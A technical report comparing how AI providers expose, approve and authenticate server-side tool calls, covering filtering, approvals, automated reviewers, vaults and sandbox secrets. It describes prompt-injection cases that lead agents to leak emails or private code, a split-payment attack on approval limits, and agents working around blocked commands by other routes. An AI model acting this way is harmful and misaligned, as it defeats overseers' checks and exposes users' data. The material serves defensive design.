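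xAI's documentation has two pages on the subject, and they disagree. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* states that the API does not return the outputs of server-side tools, which the model uses internally to write its answer. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* says that this is only the default and lists the fields that developers can request. Both pages carry the same date. The second is more specific and includes working code, so it is probably the one to follow, but a developer who found only the first would conclude that the outputs were unavailable.

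The options also depend on whether the developer uses xAI's own software library or the Responses API, whose format xAI shares with OpenAI. Through the library, a developer can request the output of every tool in the list, including searches of posts on X. In the Responses API, the web search field returns sources, and xAI lists no field for searches on X. MCP output is always present in the Responses API but absent by default in the library, so two developers using the same model and MCP server could end up with different records.

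xAI is more generous with the calls themselves. The library's `tool_calls` list includes every attempt with its arguments, even if the attempt failed. If the model tried to open a page that doesn't exist, the developer can see the address it tried. xAI also names the precise function, so the developer can tell a search from the opening of a page even though both belong to the web search tool.

### What Google leaves out

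Google's documentation has a table of the data developers can see for each built-in tool. For Google Search, the table lists the queries and, from the results, only search suggestions. For URL context, the tool that reads web pages, it lists the addresses and whether each retrieval worked, but no page text. The table covers the tool steps, not any citations in the answer.

For file search, the table has "None" in both columns, so the developer can see neither the passages the tool retrieved nor the query the model wrote. In the case of the two supplier documents, the Norvale firm could not tell from the tool steps whether the search was bad or the model misread the results.

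Google's steps also contain a `signature`, an encrypted field that Google says it uses to maintain context between requests and to check that the conversation history is authentic. It resembles Anthropic's `encrypted_content`, except that Google attaches it to the model's reasoning steps as well as to tool calls and results. In Google's recommended mode, the server keeps the conversation and handles the signatures. If the application keeps the conversation instead, it must send the signatures back.

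Of the four companies, only xAI explains why it withholds outputs by default, saying they "can be large". The same reason could apply to OpenAI's file search and code interpreter, but size is unlikely to explain why Google leaves out file search queries, which are usually a few words long.

### Code that filters results before the model reads them

In a basic web search, everything the search returns goes into the model's context. The developer may not be able to read the text, but can assume that the model had all of it. The developer can't assume this with newer versions of Anthropic's tool, which have a feature called dynamic filtering. With this feature, a search for Norvale's revenue works as follows.

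1. The model writes a program that runs one or more searches.
2. Anthropic's API starts a container and runs the program there.
3. The search results go to the program rather than into the model's context.
4. The program picks out what it needs, such as lines that mention both Norvale and revenue, and prints them.
5. The model reads the printed lines and either continues or answers.

Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (17 February 2026) introduced the feature. The company explains that search results are often irrelevant, which makes answers worse. On two tests of web research, filtering improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are deliberately hard to find, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Filtering doesn't always save money, because the model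 has to write the filtering code. Token costs fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both tests but rose for Opus 4.6.

Dynamic filtering is on by default in the web search tool from version `web_search_20260209` onwards. The developer doesn't have to add the code execution tool, because the API sets up the container itself. A developer who changes only the search tool's version number therefore also allows the model to run code on Anthropic's servers.

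The response to a filtered search contains the program, each search with its results nested under it, and the program's result. A `caller` field links each search to the program that ran it. With filtering, an auditor can no longer treat the list of search results as a record of what the model read. If the program retrieves thirty pages and prints two sentences from one of them, the response includes all thirty URLs, but the model has read only those two sentences.

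The developer can't always read the two sentences either. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library defines a type of program result, for use with web search, in which `encrypted_stdout` replaces the readable output. The error messages and return code have ordinary fields. When the API returns this type, the developer can see the program's code and the addresses of the pages, but can't read the text that went into the filter or the text that came out.

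From version `web_search_20260318`, the developer can set `response_inclusion` to `"excluded"` so that the API drops nested searches and their results from the response once the program that used them has finished. Anthropic offers this for agents that don't need the raw search content, and it makes no difference to the model, which receives only the program's output. The developer no longer gets the list of pages but still gets the program, and can read any queries written out in it, though not necessarily those the program built as it ran. Billing counts still give the number of searches. Results from searches that the model called directly always come back in full, as do those from a paused program, because the application must return them with the next request.

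The default value is `"full"`, and a developer who may later have to explain an answer has good reason to keep it. A stricter option is to set `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`, which turns off dynamic filtering. The page text is still encrypted, but every result listed in the response will have gone to the model. This setting adds text to the context and, according to Anthropic's figures, reduces accuracy somewhat.

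### Programmatic tool calling

Anthropic also offers programmatic tool calling, which lets a program in the container call the developer's own tools. The developer's application runs the tool and has the full result, while the model sees only what its program prints.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* illustrates this with a manager who asks which team members exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. Of the application's three tools, one lists the members of a department, one returns an employee's expenses for a quarter, and one returns the budget for a level of seniority. The department has 20 employees with 50 to 100 expense lines each.

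With ordinary tool calls, the model would request the team, then each person's expenses, then the budgets. All the returned lines would enter its context, and it would have to add them up itself. Anthropic puts the total at more than 2,000 lines, slightly above the top of its own range for 20 people.

With programmatic calling, the exchange runs like this:

1. The application sends the question, the code execution tool and the three tool definitions. In each definition, the `allowed_callers` field permits calls from code.
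2. The model writes a Python script. The script starts in Anthropic's container and soon needs the team list, so it pauses. The API returns the script together with a `tool_use` block for the first tool.
3. The application looks up the team and returns 20 names. These go to the script and not to the model.
4. The script resumes and asks for the budget of each level of seniority. The application returns them.
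5. The script asks for the expenses of all 20 people at once. The application runs 20 lookups and returns the lines.
6. The script adds up each person's expenses, compares the total with the budget, and prints the name, spending and limit of anyone over it.
7. The model reads the printed list of two or three people and writes its answer.

Each `tool_use` block has the same `caller` field as a filtered search, so the application can tell that a script made the request. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, if no result arrives within about four minutes, the script raises an error that the model can read.

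Anthropic says this technique reduces 200 KB of expense data to 1 KB in the model's context. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The technique works best for tasks with many lookups or large results. On a test of customer service tasks where each turn needed only one or two calls, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%.

The example also shows what the model can miss. The script calculates each person's spending with `sum(e["amount"] for e in exp)`, which adds every expense line regardless of its purpose. That works if the tool returns only travel expenses. If the tool also returned the purchase of a laptop, the script would count it as travel and might wrongly report an employee as over budget. A model given the individual lines might have detected the error, but this one receives only a name and two numbers. The application has the individual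 lines and the developer can read the script, so a developer who checked would find the mistake, though an end user who trusted the answer would not.

A safety monitor that examines only the model's context would miss nearly everything the tools returned, so it also has to cover the application's own records. The script may discard hidden instructions in a tool result before they reach the model. But it could also execute part of the result, so Anthropic warns developers to validate data from outside sources.

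Anthropic still receives the expense lines even when they stay out of the model's context, because the script that reads them runs on Anthropic's servers.

OpenAI has a similar feature, in which the model writes JavaScript and OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment with no direct network access. The response contains a `program` item with the code, a `function_call` item for each tool that the application must run, and then a `program_output` item. The developer can read the code but cannot interpret the `program` item's `fingerprint`, which OpenAI uses to resume or replay the program. OpenAI's programs can also call remote MCP servers, whereas Anthropic does not let programs call tools that come through its MCP connector.

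OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends ordinary calls when the model needs to judge each result before its next step, when an action needs approval, or when the answer must preserve citations. For example, a script that reduces twenty documents to one number may also discard the record of which document the number came from.

### Who sees the result

End users see these blocks only if the application displays them. Citations are the main exception, because providers require applications to show them. OpenAI tells developers to show clickable links wherever their interface displays information from a web search, and Anthropic requires applications to cite the original source when they show the API's output directly to users. A user may therefore see a link to a page whose text the developer never received.

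In the grid below, "provider" means the provider's systems, whether or not any employee looks at the data.

| Pattern | Developer | Provider | Model | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side tool, called directly | Everything the tool returned | What the application sends back | What the application sends back | What the application displays |
| Server-side tool with readable results (Anthropic's basic web fetch, OpenAI's MCP calls) | Full result | Full result | Full result | The answer, and anything else the application displays |
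| Server-side tool with encrypted results (Anthropic's basic web search) | URLs, titles and short quotations | Full result | Full result | The answer, with links to cited pages |
| Server-side tool with results on request (OpenAI's file search, most of xAI's tools) | The result if requested, otherwise citations at most | Full result | Full result | The answer, and any citations the application displays |
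| Server-side tool with no visible result (Google's file search) | Nothing from the tool steps | Full result | Full result | The answer |
| Dynamic filtering | The program, URLs and titles; sometimes not the program's output | Search results and the program's output | The program's output | The answer, with links to cited pages |
| Dynamic filtering with `"excluded"` | The program, without the list of search results | Search results and the program's output | The program's output | The answer, with links to cited pages |
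| Programmatic calling of a client-side tool | Everything the tool returned, the program and its output | What the application sends back, and the program's output | The program's output | The answer, and anything else the application displays |

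## Who can stop a call before it runs?

A developer can stop any client-side call, because nothing happens until the application runs it. For server-side calls, the developer has to rely on limits set in advance and on any approval step the provider has built.

### A check in the application

Suppose the Norvale firm's assistant can read the shared drive and send email, both through client-side tools. The application could pass every call through a check like this one:

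```python
def handle(call):
    decision = check(call)
    if decision == "ask":
        decision = ask_person(call)   # waits for "allow" or "deny"
    if decision == "allow":
        return run(call)
    return error_result(call.id, "Permission denied")

def check(call):
    if call.name == "read_drive_file":
        path = resolve(call.input["path"])
        return "allow" if inside(path, "planning") else "deny"
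    if call.name == "send_email":
        return "ask"
    return "deny"
```

The assistant can read files in the planning folder freely, needs a person's permission to send an email, and can do nothing else. The `resolve` function works out which file a path leads to, since `planning/../payroll/salaries.xlsx` begins in the permitted folder but ends outside it. The last line denies any tool the developer forgot to list. After a denial, the application returns an error as the tool result, and the model continues.

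A check can also keep a running total, which helps when each call looks harmless by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents ask for permission, tested an attack that splits a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one.

A denial stops one call, but the model may look for another way to do the same thing. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. General-purpose tools make this more likely. If the application refuses a `read_drive_file` call, a model that also has a shell tool can try to open the same file with a command. The developer therefore has to protect the file from every tool that can reach it.

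### Limits set in advance

A built-in server-side tool has usually finished before the developer can respond to the call, because the API doesn't wait for an answer. Even with streaming, a developer using Anthropic's web fetch or xAI's server-side tools can see the calls but can't refuse them.

The developer can still restrict the tools in the request. The main settings are:

| Setting | What it limits | What it cannot prevent |
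|---|---|---|
| `allowed_domains`, `blocked_domains` (Anthropic's web tools) | The sites the model can reach | Hidden instructions on a permitted site; confidential text in a search query |
| `max_uses` (Anthropic's web tools) | The number of searches or fetches | A harmful call within the limit |
| `max_turns` (xAI) | The number of rounds in the agent loop | Several calls in one round |
| `allowed_tools` (OpenAI's MCP tool) | The tools the model receives from an MCP server | Harmful arguments to a permitted tool; a change in what the tool does |
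| `enabled` (Anthropic's MCP connector) | The tools the model receives from an MCP server | Harmful arguments to a permitted tool; a change in what the tool does |

Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools accept a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. An entry can include a path for web search, but web fetch compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches a fetch. Blocking `example.com/private`, for example, keeps those pages out of search results but doesn't stop web fetch from opening them. Anthropic also warns that a domain containing a Cyrillic letter can look identical to a familiar one and get past a filter.

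The numerical limits control cost better than they prevent harm, since a single fetch can leak a secret. Anthropic says `max_uses` counts every fetch in a turn, including failed ones. xAI's `max_turns` is looser because it limits rounds, and the model can call several tools in parallel in each round, so a limit of three can allow more than three calls. If the developer sets no limit, xAI applies a default cap.

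Limiting the model to tools that only read data does not prevent leaks either. In OpenAI's example, a web page contains instructions to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address in a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address, even though the model has only read data. OpenAI suggests splitting such work into two requests. The Norvale firm could search the web for the supplier's revenue in the first request, then pass the figure to a second request with access to the drive but not the web. The model would then never be able to send a web query while the confidential document was in its context.

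With Anthropic's *MCP connector*, a developer can list either the tools to enable or the tools to disable. Listing the tools to enable is safer, because a disable list leaves available any new tool the server's operator adds later. If the developer misspells a name on the disable list, that tool also stays available, and the API returns no error. A beta feature lets the developer pin the tool list so that each tool's name, description and argument format can't change, but the operator can still change the code that runs when the tool is called.

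### Approvals that restore a pause

OpenAI's approval step gives the developer a chance to refuse a remote MCP call. Suppose the firm uses OpenAI's API with an MCP server for the drive and leaves the default setting in place. When the model calls the drive reader, the response contains an item like this:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_request",
  "id": "mcpr_01",
  "server_label": "company_drive",
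  "name": "read_drive_file",
  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"planning/suppliers.docx\"}"
}
```

OpenAI has not yet sent the call to the server. The application can show the request to a person or pass it to the same `check` function as before. It then answers in a new request:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_response",
  "approval_request_id": "mcpr_01",
  "approve": true
}
```

Each approval covers one call. The developer can turn approvals off for named tools, or set `require_approval` to `"never"` to turn them off for the whole server. OpenAI recommends this only once the developer trusts the server, and advises using approvals when sharing sensitive data. But its sample code for reading a user's Google Calendar sets the field to `"never"`, so a developer who copies the sample gets no approval step for private data.

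Anthropic's documentation for the Messages API's MCP connector lists no approval setting. If a developer wants a person to confirm each change to data, Anthropic recommends disabling the tools that make such changes. The developer then has to provide those operations another way, such as by connecting to the MCP server from the application. Anthropic supplies helper functions for this. The tools then become client-side tools, so the application can check each call before it runs.

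Claude Managed Agents does have approvals. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings, which a developer can apply to a whole set of tools or to a single tool:

- `always_allow` runs each call without asking.
- `always_ask` pauses the session until the application allows or denies the call.
- `auto` has Anthropic's server judge each call.

MCP tools default to `always_ask`, so that a tool newly added to a server cannot run without approval. The prebuilt agent tools, which include `bash`, default to `always_allow`, so an agent can run shell commands without asking unless the developer changes the policy. These policies don't apply to custom tools, which are run by the developer's application, and it can do its own checks.

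Under `always_ask`, the session waits indefinitely for an answer. If the application denies a call, it can send the agent a reason with the refusal, such as an instruction to use the test project instead of the live one.

The service cannot detect whether a person made the decision. The sample confirmation code in Anthropic's *Session event stream* approves every pending call, so an application that copies it will pause each time, but no one will review the call.

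A developer can't tighten the policy of a session that is already running, because changes apply only to sessions created afterwards. The application can stop a running agent by sending an interrupt. This immediately stops a response the model is writing, but can take longer to work while tools are running. An interrupt is therefore a poor substitute for an approval when a tool can do damage quickly.

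With AgentCore Gateway on Amazon Bedrock, the customer cannot turn approvals on, because AWS requires the `require_approval` field to be `"never"`. The customer has to control calls through the permissions that decide who may invoke the gateway, the gateway's own policies, and the choice of tools behind it. The gateway also logs calls, which helps afterwards but cannot stop a call from running. A customer who wrote the function behind a tool can put a version of `check` in that function. The function can easily refuse a call, but asking a person is harder because Bedrock is waiting for the function's result.

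### Letting the provider's server decide

The `auto` policy in Managed Agents hands the decision to the provider. Before a call runs, Anthropic's server considers the tool, its arguments, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It can therefore allow one `bash` command and refuse the next. There are three possible outcomes:

1. If the server judges the call safe, the tool runs.
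2. If the server judges the call high-risk, the tool does not run. The agent receives an error and the session continues.
3. If the server reaches no conclusion, the session pauses for the application's approval.

The application cannot override a denial, and the API returns an error if it tries to approve the call anyway. A developer who disagrees can choose another policy for later sessions, but in the current one Anthropic's decision is final, even if the call affects only the developer's own files. This protects developers whose applications are careless, but it also blocks valid calls that the server wrongly denies. A set of tools uses `auto` only if the developer chooses it.

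Whether the server allows a call depends largely on the user's intent, which it infers from the `user.message` events that the application posts. If the user has plainly asked for an action in these events, the server may permit a call that it would have refused without the request. Web pages, tool results and MCP server responses don't count as evidence of intent, because an attacker may have written them. It treats some calls as high-risk no matter who requests them.

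An application can undo this separation by accident. Suppose the Norvale firm sets up an agent to handle email from suppliers, and the application posts each email as a `user.message`. A supplier writes, "Delete the old price reports and send me the current list." The server treats this as the firm's own request and may allow both actions. Anthropic warns about this and advises `always_ask` for any tool that someone like the supplier should not be able to use without review.

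### How well do people review tool calls?

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from coding agents, which ask for permission often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, discussed below, approves an even larger share. A better test is whether people refuse a dangerous request, which Anthropic measured with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a research company replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

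Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so adding their judgement to the check would have achieved very little. The remaining 110 commands would have got past both.

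Anthropic ran this comparison in support of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. But independent research also suggests that people often don't look closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who review code carefully. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, and the sample does not represent all developers.

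Part of the problem is that approval prompts often don't explain what a command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products consist of a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. That study also found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it examined. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files.

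Better prompts help, but they have a drawback. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

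The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
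| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, which only reorganizes that information, may have made no difference, because the uncertainty range for its effect includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. A developer who has seen fifty harmless prompts in a row is probably less alert than the study's participants were.

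The best prompt also took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, and few developers would put up with that every day. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer does not get tired, and can examine every call without holding up the work for long. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model examines an action before it runs and labels it acceptable or unacceptable. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approval, and withholds tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

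The classifier's quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, they missed 17%, though with so few cases the figure is rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

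*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. A separate agent reviews any action that would go outside the sandbox. In an example based on internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After four of the denials Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Under manual approval, a person would have to review all 720 requests. In separate tests on invented cases of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3%.

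Both companies measured their own systems, and an independent test found much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old jobs on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Some of these never reached the classifier, because auto mode allowed edits to files in the project folder without checking them. For instance, when the classifier blocked a shell command to cancel another person's job, the agent could still delete the job's entry from a file that listed the jobs. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

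Ji and colleagues point out that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks on the boundary of what the user had authorized. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. The test does show that a reviewer's success depends strongly on the cases it reviews. The 89% in Anthropic's own experiment was for clearly dangerous commands. None of these figures measures the `auto` policy in Managed Agents, so they are only indirect evidence for a developer choosing that policy.

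The best argument for human approval is that the person who gave an instruction knows what it meant. The classifier typically errs by misreading the user's consent, and the user can settle that quickly if the prompt is clear. People also review some requests carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes up less often than a command and is easier to compare with what the user wanted.

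The case for automation is strongest for the many routine calls that people approve without reading. In simulations that assumed people tire, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that asking less often helps only if the important prompts remain. `auto` is meant to achieve this by asking the application only when the server can't decide, but a call that the server wrongly classifies as safe never reaches a person. A developer who uses `auto` can guard against this by setting `always_ask` on the tools where a mistake would be most serious. Anthropic similarly recommends that Claude Code users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

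## Whose credentials does the call use?

What a tool call can do depends on its credentials. An outside service such as a file store or an email account checks that the credential is valid and permits the operation, but it has no information about why the model made the call. If the Norvale firm's drive reader logs in with an account that can also delete files, a bug in the tool could delete them, even though the firm only wanted the tool to read them. Where the call runs matters because whoever sends the request to the service must hold the credential or have a way to add it.

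### Tokens, scopes and delegated access

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as permission to read files or send email.

Delegated access lets a person allow an application to use their account without giving it their password. Most large services handle this through OAuth, a standard that has existed for nearly two decades (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Suppose Alice, who works at Norvale, wants the assistant to read her Google Drive. The application sends her to a Google page that lists the scopes, or permissions, the application is requesting. If she agrees, Google issues the application an access token. This token soon expires, but Google can also issue a refresh token,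 which the application exchanges for new access tokens without asking Alice again.

### Four routes for a credential

| Case | Who stores the credential | Who presents it to the tool or service |
|---|---|---|
| Client-side tool | Developer | Developer's application |
| OpenAI connector | Developer, who sends it with each request | OpenAI |
| Vault | Provider | Provider |
| Lambda function on Amazon Bedrock | Nobody stores a separate token; AWS applies an access policy | The function, under that policy |

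With a client-side tool, the drive's password stays in the application, and neither the model nor the provider needs it. The password can still leak if the tool prints it in an error message, because the application would send that message to the provider as a tool result.

With a connector, the developer puts the user's token in the API request:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "google_drive",
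  "connector_id": "connector_googledrive",
  "authorization": "(Alice's access token)"
}
```

OpenAI leaves the `authorization` token out of the response and keeps it only while handling the request, so the application has to send it again each time. The application also has to get Alice's consent and keep her token safe between requests. Developers can use the same field for a remote MCP server, but the token then also goes to the server's operator. Now that OpenAI has deprecated connectors for newer models, more tokens will probably go to these operators.

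With a vault, the developer gives the provider the credential in advance. OpenAI's Agents API and Claude Managed Agents both have vaults. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault as one end user's credentials. If Alice wants an agent to summarize her Slack messages, the process is as follows.

1. Alice authorizes the application, which stores her token in her vault with the address of Slack's MCP server.
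2. The application starts a session for Alice and attaches the vault's ID.
3. The agent calls a Slack tool. Anthropic finds the credential whose address matches the server and adds the token to the request.
4. When the token expires, Anthropic gets a new one, provided the developer has supplied a refresh token.

The model never receives the token, and neither company's API returns a secret once the developer has stored it. But the provider now keeps credentials for many users' accounts, and the developer's API key becomes more useful to a thief. Anthropic has warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach that workspace's vaults to a session. A thief with the firm's key could start an agent that uses Alice's Slack token, though the thief couldn't read the token itself.

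Deleting a credential from a vault does not cancel it at the outside service. OpenAI leaves canceling it to the application and says that deletion doesn't stop a running session either. Anthropic's service rechecks credentials periodically, so a deletion takes effect even in running sessions.

With a Lambda function on Bedrock, the developer sends no token for the tool. AWS controls access through roles, each with a policy that lists the operations it permits. The function must match the calling application's roles and policy, which AWS presents as a security benefit. This rule prevents an application from using the function to exceed its own permissions, but it also means the function can't have narrower permissions than the application. If the application can write to the customer database, so can a function that only needs to read one folder. A developer who runs the tools in the application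 can give each one its own limited credential.

### Permission beyond the task

A token can permit much more than the tool does. OpenAI lists the scopes that each connector tool needs, and the entries for email, calendars and Google Drive make a useful comparison. (The table leaves out the scopes for reading the user's profile.)

| Service | What the tools do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search and read messages | `gmail.modify` |
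| Outlook email | Search and read messages | `Mail.Read` |
| Google Drive | Search and download files | `drive.readonly` |
| Google Calendar | Search and read events | `calendar.events` |
| Outlook Calendar | Search and read events | `Calendars.Read` |

The Gmail tools only read, but `gmail.modify` also lets the holder of the token send messages and move them to the trash. Google offers a read-only scope for Gmail, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it lists the broader one. Google Calendar has the same problem, because `calendar.events` permits changes to events. The Drive scope, `drive.readonly`, matches what the tools do.

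The model can't send email through this connector, because the connector has no tool for it. The extra permission matters if the token leaks, or if the developer reuses it with an MCP server that does have a sending tool. In both cases Gmail would accept a request to send email, because Alice agreed to the broader scope. A developer who reviews only the list of tools would miss this risk.

### The confused deputy problem

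A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone else led it to. A client-side tool can become one. Suppose the firm's drive reader uses one company account that can open every folder, and an intern without access to payroll asks the assistant for the directors' salaries. The drive would refuse the intern, but it accepts the company account, and the assistant passes on the answer. The developer can prevent this by having the tool use each employee's own token, so the drive applies that person's permissions.

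Personal tokens don't protect against prompt injection, though. If Alice asks for a summary of a document that contains hidden instructions, the assistant may follow them with Alice's authority, which may include access to payroll.

On the server side, the provider adds a valid token whenever the model calls the tool, whatever led the model to call it. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that gets a model to leak a customer's email address. The customer database accepts the lookup because it is authorized, and the web request that discloses the address needs no credential. Moving the tools to the provider changes who holds the token, but the model can still read the malicious page.

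A vault makes the token harder to steal but doesn't prevent its misuse. Suppose an agent has a GitHub token that covers a private project and a public one, and the vault releases it only for requests to GitHub's API. A malicious comment on the public project could lead the agent to copy private code into a public reply. The vault would supply the token for both reading the code and posting the reply, because both requests go to GitHub's API. A token limited to one project would prevent this, as would an approval step for posting if the reviewer noticed the private code.

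### Secrets inside a sandbox

An agent with a shell tool can write and run programs that read any secret in the sandbox. Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents ran the agent's code in the same container as its credentials. According to Anthropic's description of the redesign, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox instead.

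OpenAI's self-hosted sandboxes need one secret inside, because the executor has to identify itself to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore tells developers to use two keys:

- The application key can start and control sessions and pay for model use. If the developer permits it, it can also manage vaults. It stays outside the sandbox.
- The executor key, which OpenAI also calls the environment key, goes inside. Agent-written code can read it, but the key can only connect environments.

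Someone who steals the executor key might still be able to connect their own machine, so OpenAI advises keeping the key out of logs and container images and replacing it when needed.

For other secrets, OpenAI recommends a trusted proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests. A secrets manager (software that stores passwords and keys securely) isn't enough if the developer then copies the secret into the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI also says that when an MCP server runs as a process in the sandbox, any code there can read the credentials the developer gives that server through environment variables (named values that programs can read).

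Both companies run such a proxy for the sandboxes they host. In OpenAI's GitHub example, it works like this:

1. The developer stores the token in a vault under the name `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it.
2. The sandbox receives an environment variable of that name, which contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The agent's command puts the placeholder in a request to GitHub.
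4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token after the request leaves the sandbox.

If the agent prints the variable, it gets only the placeholder. If it sends the placeholder to another host, the proxy leaves it unchanged, so the recipient learns nothing useful. Anthropic also lets the developer limit the replacement to a request's headers, where most services expect a key. Replacing the placeholder in the body is riskier because agents often assemble the body from the material they are working on.

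The method fails when a program needs the real secret for a calculation, such as signing a request. OpenAI recommends then keeping the secret in the application and offering the operation as a client-side tool. Anthropic also warns that the proxy replaces secrets only in outgoing requests, so if the agent's code exchanges a stored secret for a temporary token, the new token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

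Customers who host the sandbox themselves have to provide their own proxy for these variables. Docker's *Credentials* describes one that runs on the customer's host machine and overwrites the login header of each matching request. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes let an agent complete tool calls without holding the keys, but this is true only if the customer sets up the proxy or keeps the credentials out of the sandbox in some other way.

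### What the receiving service records

When an agent uses Alice's token, the receiving service normally records Alice as the user. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a company blog, gives the example of an agent that follows hidden instructions to export a customer list at two in the morning. The security log records a permitted export by an employee, and no field shows that an agent made it unattended.

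Darinor somewhat overstates the problem, because an OAuth token usually belongs to a registered application, whose identifier (`client_id`) the service can log. An investigator might learn from this that the request came through the firm's assistant. But McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that one registration can cover several agents, and that a request may pass through other services. In these cases, the identifier doesn't show which agent acted. If the firm uses a shared account, the service's log identifies that account but not the employee who made the request.

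A standard way to record both identities has existed since January 2020. It is called OAuth token exchange, or RFC 8693, and it allows a token to carry fields like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "client_id": "company_assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "supplier_research_agent" }
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the request uses, and `act` is the program using it. If that program passes the task to another, the token can nest one `act` inside another to record the chain. According to Darinor, most agent software doesn't use this.

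McGuinness proposes consistent rules for the `act` field across several kinds of token, and a label that distinguishes AI agents from people and other software. The receiving service could then use both identities to decide whether to allow a request. For example, it could let Alice export the customer list but refuse the same request from her agent. The proposal leaves these access rules to each organization. It is one person's draft, dated 30 April 2026 and set to expire on 1 November.

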